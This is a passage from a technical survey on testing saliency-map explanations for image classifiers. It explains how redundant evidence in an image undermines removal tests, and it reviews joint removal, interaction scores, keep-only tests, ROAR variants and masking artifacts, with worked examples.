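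The controls would also need to remove features that are as active as the ones under test. Removing a random feature everywhere had almost no effect in the study, but this is expected because most features are inactive in any given image.

### Removing whole concepts

ACE, the method that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced, carries out joint removal for a whole class of images at once.

1. It takes 50 photographs of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
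2. It resizes every segment, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting feature vectors. Each cluster, minus its outliers, is a concept, such as the wheels of police vans.
3. It ranks the concepts by how often the class score rises when the network's internal representation of an image moves slightly towards the concept.

To check the ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the "smallest destroying concepts", the smallest set of concepts whose removal causes a wrong prediction. They tested the Inception-V3 network on 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They matched each segment of a photograph to the nearest concept, so removing "wheel" would take out every segment matched to it. After they removed the five highest-ranked concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

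Removing whole concepts handles redundancy between copies of a part and between different parts, which removing one region can't do. But it can also remove much of the image. Some segments are large, averaging about 7% of the image when it is divided into 15, and five concepts can include many segments. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random and in reverse order, but that doesn't ensure each order removes the same amount of the image. Part of the 80% could reflect how little of the object was left.

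Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erase concepts from the network's internal summary of the image instead of using masks. They represent each concept as a direction in that summary, which they get from text descriptions using CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They then erase a concept by removing the summary's component in that direction. Because the summary describes the whole image, this should remove every copy of the concept at once.

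What remains is redundancy between concepts, so Canizales and colleagues look for minimal sets whose joint erasure changes the prediction. For some photographs of ships, one such set is "bay" and "countryside". Since the set is minimal, erasing either concept alone leaves the label unchanged, and a method that tested one concept at a time would have dismissed both. ("Countryside" has a negative score in these photographs, so the classifier seems to use its absence as evidence.)

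Checking every combination of concepts quickly becomes impractical, because 20 concepts have more than a million subsets. If the last part of the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring a concept never takes the original label away, one run is enough to check a given set. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for this assumption but note that erasing one concept can change the strength of others. The effect of removing a set of concepts together may therefore come partly from weakening concepts outside the set.

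### Scores for pairs and groups

Other methods build joint effects into the explanation itself. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that no set of scores for individual features can accurately describe some functions, while scores for groups can. Two interchangeable regions are a simple example, because removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged but removing both changes it.

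Suppose the output is 1 if region A, region B or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. We want scores a and b that add up to the output for every combination. Showing only A requires a = 1, and showing only B requires b = 1, but showing both requires a + b = 1. The total error is

|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|

and no choice of a and b brings it below 1. Adding a third score of −1 for the pair solves the problem, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The examples in the proof are more complicated, and You and colleagues find that the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of features.

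Their method learns up to 20 groups of patches per image, runs the classifier on each group separately and adds up the weighted results. The groups aren't necessarily separate pieces of evidence. When Tomczyk and colleagues applied the method to bird photographs, the groups in an image had an average overlap of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation between a group's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was only 0.04. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.) When groups are nearly identical, removing one also removes most of the others, so the effects of removal can't be used to distinguish them.

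Interaction scores measure the joint effect directly. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, calculate them for models that rate how well an image matches a caption. In their approximation of the model, the score for two regions is

pair score = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the output with only the named regions visible. For two regions that are each enough, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Redundancy therefore has a negative sign here, while the joint drop minus the single drops gives +1 for the same pair. Neither sign is wrong, since one formula counts what regions add when they appear and the other what they take away when they disappear.

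The signs are less straightforward for larger sets. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use the Harsanyi dividend, which isolates the part of a set's value that none of its smaller subsets explains:

dividend of T = sum over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

When any one of several interchangeable regions is enough for the prediction, the dividend is −1 for two regions, +1 for three and −1 for four. A tester who relied on its sign would wrongly conclude that, with three regions, all three are required. The joint drop minus the sum of the single drops is +1 in all three cases, so it is easier to use for detecting redundancy.

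H-Sets could also miss redundant regions before it scores them. It looks for pairs of pixels where increasing one makes the logit more sensitive to the other, and keeps the pairs where this effect exceeds a threshold. Copies tend to have the opposite effect, since each matters less when the other is present. In the saturated unit min(1, a + b) from earlier, the method would find nothing. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can lead them to underestimate interactions.

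Searching all pairs also takes a lot of computation, since a 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches. For larger models, Baniecki and colleagues keep only the 72 image patches and words with the highest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. But redundancy lowers those individual scores. With ten interchangeable regions, each has a Banzhaf value of only 0.002, so the filter could discard all ten. Joint removal avoids this because it chooses regions by their similarity rather than by their individual effects.

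### Parts encoded separately

Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier whose explanations predict the effects of removal unusually well. It divides a bird into up to six parts and encodes each part, and each pair of parts, using only the patches in that part or pair. The logit is the sum of one term per part and one per pair.

On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between each part's claimed contribution and the drop after removing the part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other explainable classifiers tested. Here, removing a part meant deleting its patches from the network's input. Painting over the pixels instead gave a correlation of 0.90, and a version of the same classifier with full attention reached only 0.31. The separate encoding is therefore the main reason for the high correlation.

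The correlation was 0.93 when the parts stayed fixed, but fell to 0.62 when the classifier found the bird and its parts again after each edit. This was partly because covering a part often changed how the program cropped the image.

In such a classifier, a tester can work out the joint drop without removing anything. Suppose the wing contributes 1.0 to the logit, the tail 0.8 and the pair 0.3. Removing the wing also removes the pair term, for a drop of 1.3, and removing the tail gives a drop of 1.1. Removing both gives 2.1, because the pair term can disappear only once. The interaction is 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3, the pair term with its sign reversed. (The real classifier also rescales the pair terms that remain. Tomczyk and colleagues derived a formula that includes this step, and it predicted the effect of removing a single part to within 0.015 on 500 photographs, where the average effect was 2.7.)

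The 0.94 doesn't show that single removal is reliable for other classifiers, because this one adds up separate terms by design. Even in this classifier, a part can make a measurable contribution to the logit without deciding the label. On 60 correctly classified photographs, removing one part changed the predicted species in only 2% of cases, and replacing a part with the same part from a bird of the runner-up species changed it in 14%. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced parts one after another, in order of their contribution, the prediction changed to the runner-up in 97% of the photographs, after 1.4 replacements on average.

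### Does a loose threshold remove the whole object?

If the tester sets the similarity threshold too low, the mask will spread from the windows to the rest of the plane, and the prediction will change for almost any classifier, whether or not it uses windows. If the threshold is too high, some windows may stay visible and keep the score high. A tester who tries several thresholds and reports only the most impressive result could make nearly any region look important.

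One option is to report results for a range of thresholds, each with controls of the same size on the same object. These figures for the airliner are invented.

| Similarity threshold | Cells removed | Margin drop | Average drop for controls on the plane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

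At a threshold of 0.94, the mask leaves two groups of windows uncovered and the margin hardly falls. At 0.40, the mask and the controls both cover much of the plane, which leaves little to compare. The result at 0.80 is more informative because the mask covers all four groups and little else, and the margin falls six times as far as it does for the controls. A real effect of the windows should persist over a range of thresholds, as it does here down to 0.60.

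Clustering doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to choose the number of clusters. If the classifier represents the windows and the surrounding fuselage in nearly the same way, there may also be no good threshold for separating them, and the tester can only conclude that this part of the plane matters as a whole.

### Do larger masks distort the result?

A photograph with four covered regions looks less like the training images than one with a single covered region, so the classifier may respond to the mask itself. Control masks of equal area and shape address much of this problem because they should look about as unnatural, but they work only if everything else stays the same. Poolpol and colleagues note that removal tests are sensitive to the size of the pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures the predicted class or the correct one. A tester who blurs single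 regions but paints the joint mask grey can't attribute the difference in results to redundancy.

It also helps that the joint mask can be fairly small. The airliner's four window cells take up 8% of the grid, so masking them leaves far more of the photograph visible than the later steps of a deletion curve do.

Baniecki and colleagues deal with unnatural images by giving more weight to those with few masked patches. Each patch stays visible with probability p, so a high p means light masking. In their tests, using p = 0.7 gave a better description of the model when less than half of the input was missing, while p = 0.3 was better when more was missing.

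This solution has a drawback for redundant regions. In their method, a region's individual score is its own effect plus p times its pair scores. If two regions are each enough for the prediction, each has an individual score of 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. The score approaches zero as the images become more natural because, with very light masking, the other region is nearly always visible, just as it is when only one region is removed. The pair score is −1 for every p, so a tester who prefers lightly masked images should look at the pair scores as well as the individual ones.

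## Do keep-only tests, updated maps or retraining avoid the problem?

Removing similar regions together works only if the tester can decide which regions count as similar. The tester can avoid that decision by masking everything except the region, recomputing the saliency map after each removal, or retraining the classifier on images that lack the highlighted pixels. Retraining produces a new classifier, so the result doesn't directly test the original one.

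### Keeping one region and masking the rest

A keep-only test masks everything except the region to check whether that region is sufficient for the prediction. Similar regions elsewhere can't hide its effect, because the mask covers them too.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, compared the smallest region that allows a confident classification by itself with the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of seals, the region to keep showed only part of one seal's face, with its whiskers, and the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal". The region to remove was much larger because it had to hide the evidence from every seal. They argue that a saliency map should ideally mark a region that does well on both tests.

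Their own score tests only whether the region is enough. The tester draws the tightest rectangle around everything the map highlights, crops the photograph to that rectangle, enlarges it and runs the classifier:

score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class. Lower scores are better. Cropping avoids the false evidence that a mask can introduce. For example, a green patch might look like grass and raise the probability of "giraffe".

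However, the score penalises maps that mark every copy. Suppose two seals lie in opposite corners of a photograph. A map that marks one seal needs a crop of 10% of the image, and if the classifier gives that crop a probability of 0.90, the score is −2.20. A map that marks both needs a crop of perhaps 80%, which scores −0.17 even if the probability rises to 0.95. Lower scores are better, so the map that misses a seal is rated much more highly.

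*What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, a newer method that searches directly for a small set of pixels to keep.

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the output to preserve, such as the class probability.
2. Give every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. These weights form a soft mask.
3. Build a composite image. Pixels with a weight near 1 come from the photograph, and a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a warped, recoloured copy fills the rest.
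4. Shift, rotate or blur the composite slightly, run the classifier and compare its output with the recorded one.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference and to keep fewer pixels, then repeat steps 3 to 5, up to 2,000 times.

The SEAMS paper compares methods by keeping the 10% of pixels each method ranked highest and filling in the rest by noisy interpolation. With SEAMS, the class probability averaged 74.2% on one vision transformer and 76.3% on another, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% for the best competing method.

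They caution that the pixels SEAMS finds are sufficient only together with the composite, whose blurred parts still show the coarse layout of the scene. The 10% comparison used interpolation instead, so its result doesn't depend on the composite alone, but interpolation can also leave some of the layout in place.

### Enough alone, but unused in the full image

A region that passes a keep-only test may have contributed nothing to the original prediction. In the earlier network with maximum pooling, the four window cells had scores of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7, and only the 5.0 reached the logits. If the tester masks everything except the weakest of the four, the image-level score is still 4.7, so that cell probably passes. But removing only that cell from the intact photograph would have left the logits unchanged.

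The opposite error is possible too, since a region can matter to a compositional network without being enough on its own.

Insertion curves repeat the keep-only test with larger and larger sets of pixels. If any one of several copies is enough for the class, the insertion curve rises when the first copy appears, while the deletion curve falls only when the last copy disappears. The table shows this for the airliner, assuming that any one of the four window cells is enough and that the tester restores or covers one cell of the 7 by 7 grid at a time.

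| Order of the 49 cells | Cells restored before the class appears | Cells covered before the class is lost |
|---|---|---|
| All four window cells first | 1 | 4 |
| One window cell first, the rest at random | 1 | 38 on average |
| Completely random | 10 on average | 40 on average |

A map that finds only one of the four cells scores as well on insertion as a map that finds all four, but barely better than chance on deletion. The insertion score therefore reflects the cell that the incomplete map found but not the three it missed.

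### Diseased leaves

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, found a similar disagreement between the two scores. Their small convolutional network identifies healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants with 99.5% accuracy. They tested maps from Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs.

| Order of the pixels | Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
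|---|---|---|
| From the two saliency methods | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.356 and 0.340 |
| Random | 0.902 | 0.225 |

The maps did slightly better than random on insertion and clearly worse on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so removing a compact highlighted region leaves most of the revealing texture in place. They are describing redundancy, though they don't use the word. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such photographs.

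Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. It could explain why removing pixels in random order got a good deletion score, since this takes pixels from all over the leaf and damages every patch of diseased tissue at once. Scattered holes may also disrupt the network's prediction for other reasons.

The insertion result supports the maps less than it seems to, because they beat the random order by at most 0.03. If nearly any part of the leaf is enough, nearly any order will score well, so redundancy makes insertion less informative too. In another test, the researchers multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkens everything the map doesn't highlight. The network lost 41.5% of its confidence on average with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++. The unnatural darkening may have caused some of that loss, but the loss is still a reason to doubt that the highlighted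 regions were fully sufficient.

### Recomputing the map after each removal

A deletion curve normally follows a single ranking, which the tester computes on the intact image. If the map marks only one of the airliner's four window cells, the curve stays flat while the tester covers that cell and then sky and tarmac. It falls late, when the tester happens to reach the last window cell.

Some scores penalise a late fall heavily. Zhao and colleagues, working with forecasting models, remove 10% of the input at a time and give each step 0.8 times the weight of the one before:

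score = sum over steps j of 0.8^(j − 1) × (share of the total drop that occurs at step j)

If a map ranks all four window cells first, the classifier would stop predicting the class at the first step and the map would score 1. If a map marks only one of them and the last of the four is the 38th cell removed, the classifier keeps predicting the class until the eighth step and the map scores 0.8^7, or about 0.21.

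The tester can avoid the flat stretch by updating the map.

1. Compute the map on the intact image and cover the highest-ranked region.
2. Compute a new map on the altered image.
3. Cover the highest-ranked region that is still visible, and record the classifier's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the class changes.

Updating the map after each removal works well with a gradient-based map and maximum pooling. The gradient passes only through the highest-scoring cell, so the first map marks the cell with a score of 5.0. Once the tester covers it, the cell with 4.9 has the highest score, and the second map marks that one. After four rounds, the classifier no longer predicts the class.

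The same procedure fails when a single cell is enough to saturate the unit. While two or more of the cells are visible, the gradient is zero for all of them, so the new map is no better than the old one. A map made by removing one cell at a time has the same problem. Shapley values already give all four cells equal credit, so the tester doesn't need to update the map to find them. Updating therefore helps most when a saliency method picks out one copy and ignores the others.

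Even the best possible ranking of features can fail to give the best set at some sizes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) examines when a single ranking works at every size. The best set of two features has to include the best single feature, the best set of three has to include the best two, and so on. Redundancy can break this pattern. Suppose the tail fin adds 1 to the airliner's margin, and two groups of windows together add 3 as long as at least one group is visible. The best single feature to remove is then the tail fin, which lowers the margin by 1, but the best two to remove are the window groups, which lower it by 3.

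| Order of removal | Margin drop after one region | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail fin, then the windows | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Windows, then the tail fin | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Removing the fin does more damage than removing any other single region, but the most damaging pair to remove is the two groups of windows. A tester who updates the map and always removes the region with the largest immediate effect will start with the fin and miss that pair.

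Researchers who select features for a model often work in the other direction, discarding the *least* important feature and then recomputing the scores. *An Empirical Study of Feature Selection Granularity* (2026) recommends this because a fixed ranking can dilute or mask the importance of redundant features. In the airliner example, each of the four groups of windows scores zero when removed alone, so the procedure may discard three of them along with the sky. The last group's score then rises sharply, and the procedure keeps it. The tester finds one region that is enough for the prediction, but might rank the other three groups no higher than the sky.

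Updating the map also takes more computation. On a 14 by 14 grid, recomputing a single-removal map after every removal until no cells are left requires 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 altered images. Each new map also shows the classifier's response to a partly covered image, so it may highlight the edges of the mask.

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised a different weakness of deletion tests. A classifier's accuracy might fall because the altered images look unlike its training images, even if they contain enough information to identify the class. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new classifier on altered images.

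1. Train a classifier, then use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on each version. Hooker and colleagues trained five per version to average out chance differences.
4. Measure their accuracy on test photographs altered in the same way.
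5. Compare it with the accuracy after replacing the same share of pixels at random.

Replacing the pixels that a good saliency method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than replacing random pixels does. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. New networks trained on such altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information, which is why retraining matters.

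Three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random replacement. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

### The toy problem with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues first checked ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. Each example x has 16 features:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

The label is 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal z. The number η is noise shared by all the features, d sets how much of it each feature gets, and ε is separate noise for each feature.

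One experiment removed a linear model's features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. With retraining, the model's accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, correctly showing that the order was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the order look good.

But the formula suggests that the original model did use the twelve "uninformative" features. They contain the shared noise without the signal, so a linear model can use them to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four informative features. A retrained model can cancel the noise using those four alone. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the twelve features aren't needed to predict the label, but it doesn't show whether the original model used them.

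Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy limits their test. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or the remaining pixels carried the same information.

### Redundancy in the data or in the model?

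ROAR measures redundancy in the data, which can exist even if the original model doesn't use it. Suppose a classifier recognises airliners only by their windows, although the tail fins in the training photographs would work just as well. A saliency map marks the windows, and covering them makes the original classifier fail. But a new classifier trained on photographs with the windows covered learns to use the fins and stays accurate. ROAR then gives the map a poor score, even though it marked what the original classifier used.

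ROAR also averages over a whole collection of images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that retraining tests measure how informative a method's selected features are on average and don't directly assess the explanation of a particular image. Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar images. That is a good reason to use ROAR to compare saliency methods, but ROAR doesn't show a tester why one classifier's prediction stayed the same after one removal.

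### Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, combined retraining with updated rankings. They worked with text, where redundancy is easy to see. If a review says a film is great and that the writer really liked it, a model can recognise the review as positive without the word "great".

Recursive ROAR masks the 10% of words that rank highest, retrains the model and uses the *new* model to rank the remaining words. It then masks the next 10% and repeats. If the new model relies on "liked", a faithful ranking should put that word near the top, and the next round will mask it.

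A test on the 16-feature problem ranked the features by a linear model's weights. Recursive ROAR gave the same accuracy curve as the true order of importance, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

The difference also appeared in a real task, detecting diabetes from health records that averaged about 2,200 words or word fragments and contained many redundancies. Ordinary ROAR did not show that gradient-based rankings were faithful. With Recursive ROAR, removing the top-ranked words lowered performance well below the random baseline for both types of model tested. The area between the performance curve and the baseline curve was about 57% of the largest possible area for one model and 58% for the other.

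Recursive ROAR can still miss copies if each step removes too many words, because it chooses all the words in a step from the same ranking. In a synthetic question-answering task, masking about 30 words in one step left performance at 65%. Masking only ten, one at a time with retraining in between, lowered it to 30%.

Masking can also reveal the label to a retrained model. Suppose the word "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and the ranking marks it as important only there. If the tester masks it only in those reviews, a retrained model can recognise a negative review by the presence of "and". Madsen and colleagues note that this can make a ranking look less faithful than it is. They also acknowledge that any test with retraining evaluates a model architecture, not one particular trained model.

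### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a saliency map can get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the model. They first removed pixels at random from bird photographs in two ways, retraining a classifier after each.

| Share of the photograph removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels removed | Accuracy, one rectangle removed |
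|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the pixels left after scattered removal still give a coarse picture of the bird, whereas a rectangle removes each pixel along with its neighbours. This similarity between neighbouring pixels probably explains much of the 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues measured, so that figure doesn't mean that any tenth of a photograph is enough.

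Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it makes the removed areas more solid. The retrained classifier's accuracy fell further with blurred maps in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better score. They also tested ROAD, a variant that fills removed pixels by noisy interpolation so that a new classifier can't learn the class from the shape of the mask. Blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

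This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. ROAR is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which reports that its method lowered accuracy after retraining more than competing methods did. Given Song and colleagues' findings, such comparisons should also report how smooth each method's maps are.

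In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) criticise ROAR for removing each pixel completely or not at all. They consider two images from different classes that a classifier can tell apart if at least one pixel differs by more than a small threshold. Accuracy falls only once ROAR has removed every such pixel, so two maps that rank these pixels in opposite orders get the same score.

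Their alternative, GOAR, gradually subtracts the saliency map from the whole image and uses an image generator to keep the result realistic before retraining. This weakens all the highlighted pixels together, but it would leave a copy largely intact if the map missed it entirely.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of leftover evidence. Many saliency methods give negative scores to features that support a rival class more strongly. A large cargo door might count against "airliner" because it is more common on freighters, even though some airliners have one too. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with negative scores remain and a new classifier can learn from them. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores solves this problem,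 but it doesn't help with redundant features whose scores are close to zero.

Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to *keep* the highest-ranked pixels and retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this, but it barely distinguished between saliency methods. Redundancy could be one reason, since a method can score well by finding only one good copy of the repeated evidence. Cai and colleagues accept the easier test because they want to know whether a method finds features that influence the model, not whether it finds all the evidence in the data.

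They also propose two versions that need less computation because they fine-tune the original classifier instead of training a new one. The more restricted version trains only the last layer, which converts the network's features into class scores. With 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual training time, it was 100 times as fast as full retraining.

Freezing the earlier layers and training only a new last layer keeps the test closer to the original model. If the airliner classifier had never learned to detect tail fins, the new last layer couldn't easily start using them. But the earlier layers may already detect fins even if the original last layer gave them almost no weight. A saliency map that wrongly marked the fins as important could then pass the test, because the new last layer would learn to use them.

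## How can redundancy be told from a wrong explanation or a faulty mask?

If a tester removes a region that a saliency map highlights and the prediction barely changes, redundancy is one of at least five possible causes.

- The classifier ignores the region, and the map is wrong.
- The classifier uses the region, but a similar region stands in for it.
- The mask leaves the evidence legible. A blurred row of windows, for instance, may still look like a row of dots.
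- The classifier is so confident that its probability hardly moves, even though the margin falls.
- The mask disturbs the classifier so much that covering any region has about the same effect. The drop can be large in this case, but it is no larger than the drop for a random region, so the map looks uninformative.

### Five checks

Changing the mask, for example from blur to solid grey, should clearly lower the predicted class's score if the classifier could still use the blurred region. It should make little difference if the classifier ignores the region or if a copy is still visible elsewhere. Measuring the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up shows whether high confidence was hiding the effect of the removal.

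If the mask itself disturbs the classifier, masking a random region of the same size and shape lowers the score about as much as masking the highlighted region does.

The keep-only test needs a strong mask for the background, because if a blur leaves the windows there recognizable, almost any region will pass. Finally, if the classifier could use one copy in place of another, removing the copies together should lower the score much more than the control for that joint removal does.

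The table gives the expected results when only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Stronger or different mask | Margin | Random control | Keeping only the region | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier ignores the region | Drop stays small | Hardly falls | Similar, small drop | Class lost | No more than its control |
| Similar region stands in | Drop stays small | Hardly falls | Similar, small drop | Class usually survives | Far more than its control |
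| Mask leaves evidence legible | Clear drop appears | Hardly falls | Similar, small drop | Class survives for almost any region | Small until the mask changes |
| Probability is too near 1 | Probability still hardly moves | Falls clearly | Smaller margin drop | Depends on the region | Adds little if there are no copies |
| Mask disturbs the classifier | Drops change for all regions | Falls about equally for all regions | Similar, often large drop | Class lost for almost any region | No more than its control |

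Two causes can occur together. Suppose a saliency map marks one of the airliner's four window cells. The margin on the intact image is 3.0, and these invented figures show how far it falls.

| Cells covered | Blur | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| The marked window cell | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One cell elsewhere on the plane | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All four window cells | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Four cells elsewhere on the plane | 0.4 | 0.6 |

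Blurring the marked cell hardly lowers the margin, so high confidence isn't hiding a large effect. The controls also have small effects, so the mask isn't disturbing the classifier much. With everything else grey, the classifier still predicts "airliner" from the marked cell alone but predicts "freighter" from a cell of bare fuselage, so it can use the windows.

Covering all four cells with grey lowers the margin by 3.6 and changes the label. Covering a single cell with grey has the same effect as blurring it, and blurring all four does little more than its control. The blur left the windows legible and the copies stood in for one another, so the tester had to change the mask and cover every copy at once to see the effect. Testing the two changes only separately would have led the tester to wrongly rule out both a weak mask and redundancy.

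### Causes that the checks cannot separate

If the tail fin can stand in for the windows, removing all the windows causes only a small drop because the fin is still visible. The windows still pass the keep-only test. A classifier that could use the windows but relied only on the fin in this photograph would give the same results on both tests. Removing both the windows and the fin doesn't distinguish these two cases, because it shows only that the classifier can use the windows when the fin is missing.

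The same ambiguity affects copies. In the earlier network with maximum pooling, the cell with a score of 5.0 supplied all the evidence and the cell with 4.7 supplied none. Yet removing either cell alone barely changes the output, and either one is enough by itself for the prediction. To find out which cell the network used, the tester has to look at the network's local scores.

In a compositional network, a region that contributes slightly to the prediction is also hard to distinguish from one that the classifier ignores, because neither is enough to produce the prediction on its own and removing either has little effect. A mask that disturbs the classifier can hide every other cause, so the tester has to replace the mask before interpreting the remaining checks.

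Another check can catch some wrong maps without removing anything from the image. The tester randomises some of the network's weights and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it doesn't reflect what those weights had learned. When Mandal and colleagues randomised the last layers of their plant-disease network, its Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. The original maps had scored worse than random on deletion, but this result shows that they did depend on the learned weights, though it doesn't establish that they marked the right parts of the leaf.

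### When the mask becomes evidence

A solid mask hides more than a blur does, but it also adds visual content that can affect the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in ImageNet photographs. As they covered more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were covered first.

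The next test removed the regions that four different explanations ranked highest. One came from the ResNet itself, one from a second ResNet with a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and one was random. All four flipped the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test didn't show which explanation was best.

Removing random patches can do more damage than removing salient ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as they blacked out more and more square patches. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181 when they removed patches in random order and 0.340 when they removed the most salient ones first. They explain that scattered black squares resemble a maze, while salient patches tend to form a solid block. A random control therefore has to match the mask's shape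 as well as its area.

As another control, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) masks random pixels *within* the highlighted region. Comparing this with scattered removal across the whole image helps separate the region's importance to the prediction from the damage that isolated holes cause.

A mask's outline can also reveal the object it hides, which keeps the score up much as a second copy of the object would. For example, a black patch shaped like sunglasses is good evidence of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects exactly, then cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which usually uncovered part of the object. For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference in accuracy between the two versions was smaller with black and grey masks than with a method that hides the outline better. For some classes, such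 as T-shirts, accuracy could be higher with the whole object covered.

The mask's colour can have the opposite effect. With black masks, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse. Filling the hole with generated content is also risky because the generator may redraw the missing part.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how far unfamiliar inputs distort deletion and insertion scores. They set a network's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels it used and which saliency methods were most accurate. The rank correlation between the methods' accuracy and their deletion scores fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the researchers made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. For insertion scores, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, perhaps because insertion starts from an almost entirely masked image.

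In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) multiply each masked image's class probability by a score for how natural the image looks. The score is 1 if the masked image resembles known classes as closely as the intact photograph does, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a blank grey image does. A tester could also use a low score as a warning that the mask may have caused the result.

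### Removing a patch from a transformer

A vision transformer offers a cleaner way to remove a patch. For each patch, attention scores how relevant every patch is to it, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted sum of the patches' information.

Attention masking removes a patch without putting a black square in its place. It sets the patch's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. For example, if three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first patch changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27, which still add up to 1.

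Jain and colleagues get a similar result by deleting the patches' vectors before the first layer. They repeated their ranking test this way on a vision transformer. Deleting patches in the order ranked by the transformer's own explanation flipped its predictions fastest, while following the random explanation or the ResNet's flipped few. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends deleting patches for the same reason.

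### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can't skip patches this way, because their filters need a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore propose layer masking, which carries the mask through the network along with the image.

1. Set the masked cells to zero, then fill a narrow border inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring visible cells. Without this border, the sudden change to zero would activate filters that detect edges.
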